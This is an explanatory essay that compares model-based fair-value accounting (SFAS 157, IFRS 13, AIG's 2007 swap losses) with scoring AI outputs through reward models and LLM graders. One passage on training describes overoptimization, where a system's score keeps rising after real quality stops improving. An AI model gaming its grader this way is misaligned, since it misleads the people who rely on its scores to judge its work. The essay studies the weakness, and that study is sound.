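# What Accounting for Model-Valued Assets Teaches About Judging AI by Learned Graders

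## What is a model-based score, and what is a realized outcome?

Much of what companies own has no market price. A loan to a mid-sized manufacturer, for example, may never be sold. When a company must report a value for such an asset in its accounts, its staff compute one with a model. Accountants, auditors and bank supervisors have written many rules for these values, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested both the values and the rules.

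Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, and they too use a model's estimate in place of an observed result. Their systems write reports, essays and advice for which no answer key exists, and developers often report the quality of that work as a model-based score, which comes from another AI model rather than from observing what the work achieved.

### A loan and a thousand reports

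Suppose a bank has lent money to a manufacturer and must report what the loan is worth on the last day of the year, but nobody has offered to buy it and repayment is a year away. JPMorganChase's *audited financial statements 2025* show $70.7 billion of its $1.49 trillion in loans at fair value, the accounting term for an estimated sale price. The bank seldom has an observed market price for the business loans in this group. Where market data are limited or missing, it estimates the value from the cash it expects to receive, with assumptions about credit risk, early repayment and collateral.

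Suppose a laboratory's AI system has written 1,000 research reports that no client has read, and the laboratory wants to publish a figure for how good they are. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so it has a second AI model score each report. This is also common practice. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to score AI-written reports in one comparison and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) reports that most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) in this area also use AI models as graders, because a research report has no single reference answer to check against.

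A realized outcome is the result of a real test. For the loan, that is the price a buyer paid or the cash the borrower repaid. For a report, it is a client accepting the work, and for software, it is a maintainer (the person in charge of a project) merging the code. The bank and the laboratory both publish before they have any such result.

### Fair value and mark to model

The bank's figure is the loan's fair value. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines fair value as the price a firm would receive if it sold the asset on the measurement date, in an orderly transaction between market participants. The measurement date is the day the accounts describe. An orderly transaction allows the usual time for marketing, which rules out a fire sale. Market participants are independent, informed buyers and sellers who are not forced to trade.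 Even if the bank intends to hold the loan until the last payment arrives, fair value is still the price of a sale on the measurement date.

The definition applies even if nobody trades the asset. The firm must then estimate the price it would get if it sold the asset on that date.

The Basel Committee's *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019), written for banks and their supervisors, distinguishes two ways to value a holding. A bank marks to market when it values the holding, at least daily, at prices readily available from independent sources, such as an exchange or several reputable brokers. It marks to model when it reports a value computed by a model, which the Committee wants banks to do only when they cannot mark to market. Accounting rules also rank values in three levels by how much market evidence supports them.

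A common model for a loan is the discounted cash flow. It takes the cash the bank expects and shrinks it to a value today:

$$V = \frac{(1-p)\,F + p\,R}{1+d}$$

Here F is the payment the borrower has promised to make in one year, R is what the bank would recover after a default, p is the default rate (the chance that the borrower fails to pay), and d is the discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would want for waiting and bearing the risk. Suppose the manufacturer owes $1,000,000 and the bank would recover $400,000 after a default. The discount rate is 8 percent, made up of 5 percent for a riskless investment and 3 percent for risk. These rates come from one of the IFRS Foundation's worked examples.

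| | Default rate 2% | Default rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cash in one year | 988,000 | 940,000 |
| Discount rate | 8% | 8% |
| Value today | 914,815 | 870,370 |

The contract, borrower and date are the same in both columns, but changing one assumption lowers the value by about 44,400 dollars, or nearly 5 percent.

Market prices can sometimes help a bank set the assumption. In another example from the IFRS Foundation, an asset that promises 1,200 in a year sells for 1,083, so its buyers are earning 10.8 percent on the promised sum. The holder of a comparable asset that promises 800 can divide by 1.108 to get a value of 722. That market rate already includes an allowance for default, so it should be applied to promised cash. A bank that applied it to the expected cash in the table, which already excludes the likely losses, would count those losses twice. When no comparable asset trades,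 the default rate is an unobservable input that the bank must estimate, often from its own records.

A year later the manufacturer either pays 1,000,000 dollars or defaults. Neither result equals the bank's value of 914,815 dollars, but neither proves it wrong, because both can happen when the chance of default is 2 percent. The bank can test its default rate only on many similar loans, and the value itself only by selling the loan.

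### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model assigns a numerical score to an AI system's output, and it is trained on a large set of preference judgments. For each judgment, a person, or sometimes another AI model, compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Nobody records how good either response is, so the training procedure has to infer scores from the choices.

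The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard starting point. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the preferred response. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so the adjustment is larger when the judge picked B.

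*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical model-based score. It starts with an open language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, adds a layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number, and trains the resulting model on human preference pairs. The paper calls this number a proxy for the quality of a response.

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the probability at 73 percent. Pairwise choices can determine only the differences between scores, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so a score of 102 has meaning only in comparison with another score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its performance on pairs it has not seen, its calibration and the behavior that results from using it.

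### How an AI grader applies a rubric

An AI grader, which many engineers call an LLM judge, is a language model that scores another system's output, usually against written criteria. It needs no preference training. The operator gives it the task, the output and a rubric, and it returns a verdict on each criterion.

The rubric breaks the question of whether a report is good into many smaller ones. *ReportLogic* (2026) finds this design in most recent benchmarks for long reports. The rubric in *DEER* (2025) has 7 dimensions, 25 sub-dimensions and 101 criteria. ResearchRubrics, one of the benchmarks the LongCat developers used, has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 requests, or about 26 per request.

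A program then combines the verdicts. On another benchmark in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the overall score is the fraction of criteria each report met, averaged across tasks. Suppose one report meets 18 of its 24 criteria (0.75) and another meets 15 of 30 (0.50). The overall score is then 0.625. Pooling all 54 criteria would give 0.611 from the same verdicts.

*DEER* warns that in earlier methods even a subdivided rubric could depend substantially on the model that specified and applied it. Scales also vary. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares three software tools that score "faithfulness", meaning how closely an answer keeps to its source material. One gives a number from 1 to 5, one gives 0 or 1, and one gives yes or no, and each uses different instructions. The same grader can also score the same text differently when someone rewords the instructions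 or runs it again.

### Unit tests and near-outcomes

Some AI work can be graded without a learned model. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. In Huyen's example, a function for the greatest common divisor must return 5 when it receives 15 and 20. Huyen advises developers to use such checks for tasks that allow them, though essay writing does not.

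A passed test is still not a realized outcome. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and a maintainer may refuse code that passes all of them if it is hard to read or solves a problem the project does not have. But tests do provide a fixed standard, so two people who run the same test on the same code should get the same result.

Human reviewers can come closer to the outcome. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI systems real freelance projects, has reviewers compare each AI deliverable with one from a human professional. According to Scale Labs, the reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as satisfying the brief at least as well. The share of projects that meet this standard is the "automation rate". It is still an estimate of an outcome, because no client is paying for the AI version, but it comes from people who can see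 the finished work and the client's brief. Replacing those people with a model can change the estimate a great deal. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that an AI grader gave two new systems automation rates more than twice those from human reviewers.

### A report to outsiders, or a target for training

Laboratories publish model-based scores so that customers, investors and other researchers can see how a system performs. They also use these scores to train the system. The system produces responses, the reward model or grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

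Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the tools behind these two uses are closely related. Both score the quality of generated content, and both need to agree with human judgment. Yet the two research communities work largely apart, and Gehrmann found that fewer than 10 percent of citations crossed from one field to the other. The tools do differ in scope, since a published metric tends to measure something narrow, such as translation accuracy, while a reward model may have to cover every kind of request, along with its developer's policy on which requests to refuse.

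Using scores to train an AI system has no close match in loan valuation. A bank that overvalues a loan has a wrong number in its accounts, but the error doesn't change the loan. An AI system in training changes in response to its scores, including their errors. With enough training, the score can keep rising after true quality has stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

### Who plays which part

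At JPMorganChase, the staff who take the risks supply the fair values. A Valuation Control Group in the finance department, independent of those staff, verifies the values. The outside auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, makes its own estimates for a sample of instruments whose values depend on significant unobservable inputs and compares them with the bank's. The accounting rules do not cover AI scores, so the pairing below is an inference from what each party does.

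| Part | For the bank's loan | For the laboratory's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The bank, through its risk-taking staff | The laboratory that built the system and publishes the score |
| Model | Discounted cash flow | Reward model or AI grader |
| Internal control | Valuation control staff | Evaluation staff who did not build the system, if there are any |
| Auditor | Independent accounting firm | Outside evaluator who checks or repeats the scoring |
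| Investor | Shareholders and lenders who read the accounts | Customers, funders and others who read the results |
| Counterparty | The buyer of the loan, or the borrower who repays it | The client, user or maintainer who accepts or refuses the work |

The analogy is weakest for the counterparty. A buyer puts up money and so has a strong reason to argue about the price, whereas someone who reads an AI-written report under a flat subscription may find it useless and close the window without recording that judgment anywhere.

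A larger difference is that a fair value is an amount of money. The bank can add it to its other assets and compare the total with its debts. At least in principle, someone could also trade the asset at that price. If an investment fund thinks the manufacturer's loan is worth more than 914,815 dollars, it can make an offer, and the offer is evidence of the loan's value. Two laboratories that disagree over whether a report deserves 0.6 or 0.8 cannot get evidence this way, because they have nothing to buy or sell.

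The bank also has the advantage of knowing what it is trying to estimate. JPMorganChase concedes that other firms, with other methods or assumptions, could reach a different fair value for the same asset, but they would all be estimating the price of a sale on a given day. A grader that scores the "quality" of AI output may be estimating several things. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), three experts scored each of 200 AI-written reports from 0 to 100, separately for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

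Suppose one report earns 90 for comprehensiveness and 50 for insight, while another earns 65 and 80. With equal weights, the second wins by 72.5 to 70. If comprehensiveness counts for 70 percent of the score, the first wins by 78 to 69.5. A client who needs only one report will decide between them, and the next client may choose differently.

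## What did accounting rules require of a value that came from a model?

A bank that values a loan with a model is estimating what the loan would sell for. For many years US accounting rules defined that price in several ways and gave firms little guidance on estimating it. In September 2006 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, issued a single definition and method in Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 157 (SFAS 157). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the rules for most other countries, was considering the same problem and published the American text for comment in *Fair Value Measurements* (2006).

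SFAS 157 governed how firms measured fair value, but only where another rule already called for it. Miller and Bahnson, two accounting professors, noted that its appendix lists more than 60 such rules. The standard applied to financial years beginning after November 15, 2007, so most companies first used it in early 2008, during the financial crisis. The US rules are now Topic 820 of FASB's Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 820). The international standard, IFRS 13, followed in 2011 and is nearly identical.

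### An exit price

Fair value is an exit price, the price a firm would receive for selling the asset. The price it paid is an entry price, and the two can differ. Miller and Bahnson give the example of a specialized machine that a company buys at a high price but could sell only for much less. The gap is usually smaller for a loan, though securities dealers make their living from it.

Under SFAS 157, the firm has to use the assumptions that buyers and sellers would use, including their attitude to risk. If buyers would demand a lower price because the payments are uncertain, a model that leaves out this discount does not produce a fair value, even if the discount is hard to estimate.

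FASB does not let firms discount the value of a large block of shares traded in an active market, even if selling them all at once would push the price down. Firms must multiply the quoted price by the number of shares. An accounting task force had confirmed that large blocks sell at a discount, but it also found that firms' methods of estimating the discount were largely subjective. FASB had argued in an earlier standard that such adjustments would make reported values less reliable and harder to compare.

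### The three levels

Both standards sort the inputs to a valuation into three levels.

| Level | Input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unadjusted quoted price in an active market for the identical asset | The closing price of a listed share |
| 2 | Any other input that the firm can observe, directly or indirectly | The price of a similar bond, or a published interest rate |
| 3 | An unobservable input | A default rate from the bank's own records |

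SFAS 157 requires a firm to use observable inputs as far as it can. When it has none, the firm uses its "own assumptions about the assumptions" that market participants would make. It can start from its own data, but it must adjust them if reasonably available information shows that they would assume something else. It does not have to search exhaustively for that information.

Critics doubted that the price of an imaginary sale in an imaginary market would be relevant to investors, and some FASB members shared their concerns. The board treated this as a question about when to use fair value, and left that question to other standards.

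The levels rank inputs, not models, so a discounted cash flow model can produce a Level 2 value for one loan and a Level 3 value for another. When a valuation uses inputs from different levels, the whole value takes the level of the lowest-level input that is significant to it. Neither standard gives a numerical threshold for "significant", so firms must use judgment.

### How one assumption moves an option to Level 3

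SFAS 157 includes the example of a three-year option to buy a listed share at a fixed price. Most of the inputs a firm needs to value the option are easy to find. The contract states the fixed price and the expiry date, the stock exchange publishes the share price, and the bond market supplies an interest rate. The remaining input is volatility, a measure of how widely the share price is likely to swing over the three years.

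A firm valuing a three-year option on a share can work out the volatility implied by the prices of one-year and two-year options on that share, if they trade, and extend it to the third year. The result is a Level 2 input if prices of three-year options on comparable companies support it. Without such evidence, the firm may have to use the share's past volatility, which is a Level 3 input because it usually differs from what buyers now expect.

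Suppose the share price and the fixed price are both $100, the interest rate is 3 percent and the share pays no dividend. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula values the option at $21.05 if volatility is 25 percent and at $27.34 if it is 35 percent. The difference is about 30 percent of the lower value, so volatility is a significant input and the option belongs in Level 3, even though the firm can observe every other input.

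A value that depends on an unobservable input can still be in Level 2. In another example from the standard, a firm values a ten-year interest rate swap (an exchange of fixed for variable interest payments) using market rates that stop at year nine. The swap stays in Level 2 if any reasonable estimate for the tenth year would make little difference to its total value.

### Calibration to the price paid

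A firm that has just bought an asset has at least one piece of market evidence, the price it paid. If that price was fair value and the firm will later value the asset using a model with unobservable inputs, it must first calibrate the model to return the purchase price. This requirement appeared in a footnote to SFAS 157 and is in the main text of IFRS 13. Calibration can show that the model leaves out some feature of the asset.

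The model valued the manufacturer's loan at $914,815, using a default rate of 2 percent and a discount rate of 8 percent. If a bank buys this loan from another lender for $900,000, it can make the model match that price by raising only the discount rate, to 9.8 percent, or only the default rate, to 4.7 percent.

Both versions now return $900,000, so that price alone cannot show which is right. Their values will differ as soon as conditions change. For example, if bad news soon leads the bank to set the default rate at 10 percent, the version with the higher discount rate values the loan at about $856,300, and the other at about $870,400. IFRS 13 therefore requires the bank to check the model against market data, such as the prices of similar loans, at each later measurement date.

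### Day-one gains

Without calibration, the bank in this example would report a profit of $14,815 on the day it bought the loan. Accountants call this a day-one gain. The borrower has not paid anything yet, and the profit exists only because the model's estimate of the loan's value is higher than the price the bank paid.

Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, became the best-known example of a company that booked profits this way. When it signed a long-term contract, it could record its own estimate of the profit from every year of the contract. In 2000 it agreed with the video rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet for 20 years. Enron recorded about $110 million in profit from the venture while the service was still in trials, and the partnership ended in March 2001.

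In 2002 FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force restricted day-one gains on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Under a footnote to Issue 02-3, a firm had to record a new derivative at the transaction price unless observable market evidence supported a different value, so a model built on the firm's own assumptions could not by itself justify a gain.

SFAS 157 removed this restriction. FASB reasoned that entry and exit prices are different things, so a firm should not presume that the price it paid is fair value, although it often will be. The standard lists circumstances in which the two may differ:

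- the buyer and seller are related
- the seller is under duress
- the price covers something more than the asset itself
- the firm bought in one market and would sell in another.

Dealers often buy in one market and sell in another. Suppose a dealer buys the manufacturer's loan from a customer for $900,000 and normally resells such loans to other dealers. Its model estimates that they would pay $914,815. Under the US rules since SFAS 157, the dealer can report the $14,815 difference as profit on the day it buys the loan. Some of that profit is an ordinary trading margin, but the total depends on a default rate that the dealer chose.

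Firms that had held back day-one gains under the 2002 restriction also had to record them when they adopted SFAS 157. These gains went directly into retained earnings (profits kept from earlier years), so they never appeared in any year's reported profit. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed a sample of companies' first reports under the new standard and found that most had no significant adjustment of this kind.

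International rules stayed stricter. *Is Fair Value Changing?* (Prudhomme, Mills and Nye, 2011) lists day-one gains among the few remaining differences between the two systems. IFRS 13 leaves these gains to the standard on financial instruments, now IFRS 9, which bars a firm from reporting a gain immediately if it rests on unobservable inputs. The firm must defer the gain and can recognize it later only as changes occur in factors, including time, that buyers would consider when setting a price. Under these rules, a dealer with the same loan and model would report no profit on the first day.

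### What firms disclosed in 2008

FASB expected Level 3 values to be less reliable, and it required firms to show how much they depended on these values. Each quarter, a firm had to publish a table of its fair values by level. The sample table in SFAS 157 shows $260,000 of assets: $205,000 in Level 1, $25,000 in Level 2 and $30,000 in Level 3.

Miller and Bahnson suggest that an investor could use this table to estimate how far off the total might be. If Level 1 values are accurate to within 1 percent, Level 2 to within 5 percent and Level 3 to within 20 percent, the total could be off by about $9,000 in either direction. With these percentages, which are only an illustration, Level 3 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the possible error but less than an eighth of the assets.

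For Level 3, firms also had to publish a reconciliation, a table showing what changed the balance during the period. Here is one for an imaginary bank's Level 3 loans.

| Level 3 loans | $ million |
|---|---|
| Balance on January 1 | 100 |
| Gains included in earnings | +12 |
| Purchases | +20 |
| Sales | −15 |
| Repayments | −10 |
| Transfers into Level 3 | +40 |
| Transfers out of Level 3 | −5 |
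| **Balance on December 31** | **142** |
| Part of the gains that is unrealized, on loans still held | 9 |

The balance grew by 42 percent, although the bank sold and collected more than it bought. Most of the growth came from transfers. Loans worth $40 million moved into Level 3 because the bank could no longer observe a significant input, perhaps because similar loans had stopped trading. The gains added another $12 million.

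The last line shows how much of the gain the bank has not yet realized through a sale or repayment. If its total profit for the year was $30 million, $9 million of it, or 30 percent, came from raising the model-based values of loans it still owned.

Some companies objected to disclosing unrealized gains. They argued that it would require expensive changes to their systems and that readers might wrongly treat such gains as inferior to realized ones. Investors and analysts whom FASB consulted strongly supported the disclosure because it let them separate the most subjective part of earnings from the rest. Companies then told the board they could provide the figures at reasonable cost as a reconciliation.

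The 2006 version was less detailed than the table above. A firm could combine purchases, sales and repayments in one line, which here would show −5. It could also combine transfers in and out. Both current standards require separate figures.

Even the detailed reconciliation table does not let readers compare the bank's earlier values with the prices it later received. Suppose the bank valued one loan at $18 million and then sold it for $15 million. The table would combine that $3 million loss with gains on other loans and report only the net gain of $12 million, so readers could not see the loss.

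Once a year, firms also had to describe their valuation techniques and any changes to them, but they did not have to disclose the assumptions they put into the models. Some commenters on the draft had asked FASB to require standard disclosures of discount rates and other assumptions, and figures showing how values would change if the assumptions did. FASB declined both requests, partly because in some cases firms would have had to disclose an overwhelming amount of information to make the disclosures meaningful.

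### The SEC's letters to finance chiefs

The crisis soon made these omissions matter more. In March 2008 staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the reports of listed companies, wrote to the chief financial officers of about 29 financial institutions. The SEC's *Sample Letter Sent to Public Companies on MD&A Disclosure* (2008) concerns the part of a company's report where managers explain its results. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2008), an organization for the audit profession, SEC staff stressed that they had not changed the accounting rules.

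The staff asked firms with material Level 3 values to explain how they had chosen their unobservable inputs. They also suggested other disclosures, depending on each firm's circumstances:

- Level 3 assets as a share of all assets at fair value
- for large transfers into Level 3, which inputs the firm could no longer observe and what it had gained or lost on those assets
- the types of loans behind its asset-backed securities, with their years of issue and credit ratings
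- how it used market indices, and why it had adjusted values in response to them
- a range of values around each estimate, with reasons for the range.

The staff made two other suggestions about realized outcomes. Firms could say whether managers expected the amounts received when assets matured or settled to differ materially from their fair values, and if so, why. Firms could also describe how they validated their models, including whether they back-tested them by comparing earlier estimates with later outcomes. A firm could follow the second suggestion by describing its procedure without publishing how far off its estimates had been.

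SEC staff sent a second *Sample Letter Sent to Public Companies on MD&A Disclosure* (2008) in September. Deloitte's *SEC letter on fair value measurements* dates it to September 16, the day the US government rescued the insurer AIG. By then trading had almost stopped in many markets. The staff asked firms how they decided that a market was inactive and how they had changed their discount rates to allow for the lack of buyers. FASB issued more guidance on the first question in April 2009.

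They also asked about prices from brokers and pricing services. A broker's quote can look like market evidence even if the broker produced it with a model and doesn't have to trade at that price. They asked firms to consider disclosing how many quotes they obtained for each asset, whether the quotes were binding, and whether the brokers had used observable data or their own models.

### The 2011 amendments and the rules today

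In 2011 FASB amended its rules in a joint project with the IASB and made several of these suggestions compulsory. Firms had to give figures for their significant unobservable inputs, describe how they arrived at Level 3 values, and explain in words how a change in the inputs could affect those values.

The US and international rules have since diverged slightly. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-13* (2018) removed some disclosure requirements and added others, as the table shows.

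| Disclosure | SFAS 157, 2007–2009 | US after 2011 | US after 2018 | IFRS 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair values by level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Level 3 reconciliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unrealized Level 3 gains in earnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfers between Levels 1 and 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Valuation techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figures for unobservable inputs | No | Yes | Yes, with range and weighted average | Yes |
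| Description of the valuation process | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity or uncertainty, in words | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity, in figures | No | No | No | Yes, for financial instruments |

The US rules require less of companies whose securities do not trade publicly. For example, these companies need not give the range and average of their inputs or the full reconciliation.

The weighted average makes the range more informative. Suppose a bank reports that its default rates run from 1 to 30 percent. Most of its loans could be near either end. If it adds that the average, weighted by loan value, is 3 percent, readers know that the high rates apply to only a small part of the total.

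The largest remaining difference between US and IFRS disclosure rules concerns how sensitive a value is to its assumptions. A US bank that holds the manufacturer's loan can explain that a higher default rate would reduce the loan's value. A bank under IFRS 13 must also state how much the fair value would change if a reasonably possible change in its assumptions would alter it significantly. If a default rate of 10 percent is reasonably possible, that amount is about $44,400 for this loan.

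Before the 2011 amendments, FASB had proposed a similar requirement that would have made firms account for how inputs move together. Default rates, for example, tend to rise when the prices of repossessed property fall. FASB left the requirement out of the final rules and expected to return to it in a separate project. Under IFRS 13, firms decide which alternative assumptions are reasonably possible, but they must disclose how they calculated the effect.

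## How did model-based values fail between 2007 and 2009?

In December 2007 the American insurer AIG told investors that a set of its contracts had lost about $1.5 billion in value. Twelve weeks later it reported that they had lost $11.5 billion for the year. By September 2008 the cash it owed on these contracts had helped bring it close to bankruptcy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, later collected emails, auditors' notes and transcripts that record the estimate almost step by step.

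### What AIG had sold

The contracts were credit default swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a company that buys a large pool of bonds and pays for them by issuing securities in layers. The top layer, which bankers call "super senior", is paid first, and the bottom layer takes losses first. If the layers beneath the super senior layer make up 20 percent of the pool, its owners lose nothing until the pool has lost more than 20 percent.

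The seller of a credit default swap receives a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's losses if the bonds default. AIG Financial Products, an AIG subsidiary run by Joseph Cassano, had sold swaps on about $78 billion of the super senior layers of bond pools. The pools held some 20,000 bonds, many backed by US home loans.

Cassano told investors he thought of the swaps as insurance. They were custom-made and had no two-way market, and AIG intended to hold them until they expired. But accounting rules classed them as derivatives, so AIG had to report them at fair value.

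### How the model worked

AIG used an adapted version of the Binomial Expansion Technique, a model the rating agency Moody's developed in 1996. AIG worked out each bond's implied chance of default from credit spreads, the extra yield buyers demand for holding a risky bond, and did not use credit ratings.

Bonds backed by similar loans tend to default together, and the model allows for this with a diversity score. It replaces the real pool with a smaller, imaginary pool of identical bonds that default independently. The more closely the real bonds move together, the lower the score and the fewer the imaginary bonds. If the score is D and each imaginary bond has a chance p of defaulting, the probability of exactly j defaults is

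$$P(j)=\binom{D}{j}\,p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{D-j}$$

For each possible number of defaults, the model calculates how much of the loss would reach the super senior layer. It then averages these losses, weighted by their probabilities.

In a hypothetical $1 billion pool, the lower layers absorb the first $200 million of losses, and every default costs half the bond's value. With a diversity score of 10, each imaginary bond is worth $100 million and loses $50 million if it defaults, so the super senior layer starts losing money at the fifth default. The table shows that layer's expected loss, ignoring interest and timing.

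| | Chance of default 10% | Chance of default 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score 10 | $0.09 million | $10.5 million |
| Diversity score 5 | $0.90 million | $19.6 million |

In the top row, tripling the chance of default multiplies the expected loss by more than 100. A modest error in the spreads can therefore cause an enormous error in the swap's value.

James Bridgwater, the AIG executive who explained the model to investors, argued that its great advantage was being able to take all its main inputs from independent market sources. AIG later added a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the pool through many random scenarios. AIG needed the simulation to value features such as triggers that divert cash from the lower layers to the top one when the pool deteriorates.

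### The estimate of December 5, 2007

Until October, AIG fed the model an outside firm's generic spreads for asset-backed securities. For October it adjusted these spreads using the ABX, a set of indices of subprime mortgage bonds. On this basis, the swaps had lost $352 million by the end of September and $899 million by the end of October.

For November, AIG switched to prices for the actual bonds in the pools. The most direct of these came from the CDOs' managers. The loss rose sharply, but AIG made two deductions before reaching a total. The figures come from a filing reproduced in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The 12/5/07 Representation*, a staff document on the December estimate.

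| Loss in value during 2007, as of November 30 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Loss calculated from bond prices | 5,964 |
| Deduction for cash diversion features | −732 |
| Deduction for "negative basis" | −3,628 |
| **AIG's estimate** | **1,604** |

At an investor conference on December 5, Cassano put the total at about $1.5 billion. AIG later refined the inputs slightly. Cassano added "Or mark-to-model loss" when an analyst called part of it a mark-to-market loss.

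AIG had a respectable argument for the larger deduction. A bond buyer needs cash up front, unlike someone who sells a swap on the bond. When cash is scarce, bond buyers demand extra yield, so the bond's price can fall even if default is no more likely. If the bond then has a spread of 5 percent and a swap on it costs 3 percent a year, the basis, which is the swap's cost minus the bond's spread, is negative 2 percentage points. AIG reasoned that its swaps had lost less value than the bonds, and it estimated the difference at $3.6 billion. But to measure the difference properly, AIG needed prices for swaps on these CDOs, and hardly any traded.

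Cassano and Bridgwater both told the conference that bonds and swaps had different values and that the model had to allow for this. Bridgwater also mentioned the cash diversion features. Neither said how large the adjustments were. An investor who listened closely could have learned that AIG made adjustments, but not that they removed 73 percent of the loss.

The filing also reports that the older method, which used generic spreads, would have put the loss at the end of November at $2.551 billion before deductions and $1.687 billion after allowing for cash diversion. Using bond prices more than doubled the gross loss, but the negative basis deduction brought the net loss back to within $83 million of the older method's. Because the two results were close only after a deduction that AIG soon admitted it could not reliably quantify, their agreement was weaker evidence for the estimate than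 such agreement usually is.

### The February disclosure and the year-end loss

AIG published the two deductions on February 11, 2008. It planned to keep the deduction for cash diversion in its year-end accounts but drop the one for negative basis. It also reported that its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had found a material weakness in AIG's controls over how it valued the swaps, meaning a flaw serious enough that the controls might miss a material error in its accounts. AIG's share price fell 11.7 percent after the filing, from $50.68 to $44.74.

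PwC's lead partner gave AIG's audit committee two reasons for the finding in March, according to the minutes (AIG, 2008). There had been large errors connected with the models, and staff had been slow to pass key data on negative basis and collateral to senior managers.

On February 28, AIG (2008) reported a loss on the swaps of $11.12 billion for the fourth quarter and $11.47 billion for the year. The Commission's document compares the December estimate with the quarterly figure, but the annual figure is the better comparison because the estimate covered the year to date. AIG's *Conference Call Credit Presentation* attributes $11.25 billion of the annual loss to swaps on the CDOs discussed here, which leaves about $0.22 billion for swaps on other assets. This split allows a rough breakdown of the increase from the December estimate.

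| From the December estimate to the annual loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| AIG's estimate for November 30 | 1.60 |
| Negative basis deduction dropped | +3.63 |
| Change between November 30 and December 31 | +6.02 |
| Swaps on other assets | +0.22 |
| **Loss reported for 2007** | **11.47** |

The dropped deduction therefore explains about 37 percent of the increase, and the later valuation date about 61 percent. That 61 percent reflects more than falling market prices, because AIG was still collecting data and refining its methods at the end of the year. *AIG Post $5 Billion Q4 Loss* splits the quarter's loss similarly, with $4.88 billion for October and November and the rest for December.

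AIG maintained that these were accounting losses and would mostly reverse as the swaps ran to maturity. Its presentation compared the $11.25 billion with a loss of only $0.90 billion in a severe stress scenario. But the lower figure also came from a model, and it estimated how much AIG would eventually pay out, not what someone would charge to take over the swaps at the end of 2007.

### Who knew about the deduction

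AIG's senior executives said they had not known about the negative basis deduction in December. Chief executive Martin Sullivan told the Commission's staff that he learned of it in February 2008. Elias Habayeb, a finance executive, said he found it in late January in a spreadsheet attached to an email. Chief financial officer Steven Bensinger said Habayeb then told him about it. An entry in PwC's audit papers supports their accounts, describing the deduction as apparently unknown to senior management until early February.

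Cassano said he had told all of them, and PwC, before the conference. Several documents support this account too. According to PwC's notes of a November 29 meeting, which Sullivan and Bensinger attended, Cassano spoke of the need to quantify the difference between swap and bond prices, which could be as much as 10 percent but was subject to change. A PwC partner wrote on a spreadsheet that such an adjustment could produce a gain of $3.5 billion. Cassano also emailed Habayeb, Bensinger and others that the valuation included such an adjustment.

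The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The notes are good evidence that executives and auditors had heard of the adjustment and that at least one auditor knew roughly how large it was. They are weaker evidence that anybody told Sullivan that AIG had subtracted $3.6 billion from the figure it was about to publish. PwC's later complaint about slow escalation fits either account.

The SEC and the Department of Justice investigated the December estimate. In 2010 federal prosecutors decided not to pursue fraud charges against Cassano (The Independent, *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss*). Cassano testified that year that he had been truthful about the accounting losses and had tried to estimate them accurately (Insurance Journal, *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG's Cassano, Goldman's Lewis*, 2010).

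### Goldman Sachs's lower prices

AIG had received outside evidence about its values months before the conference. Goldman Sachs was its largest critic among the banks that had bought swaps. Their contracts required AIG to give Goldman cash collateral if the protected securities fell far enough in value, so Goldman had to put a price, or "mark", on each security.

In July 2007 Goldman cut these marks sharply. In *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products*, an exchange of internal Goldman emails, Ash and Friedman (2007) explain that Goldman's traders thought the old marks were stale because the bonds had hardly traded. The traders now valued some of the bonds at 20 to 25 points below face value, up from a discount of about 6 points. This lowered the marks on about $23 billion of super senior holdings by an average of 10 points. Friedman also wrote that other dealers had not yet made such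 cuts. On July 27 Goldman asked AIG for $1.81 billion. AIG disputed the call and put the figure at $64 million.

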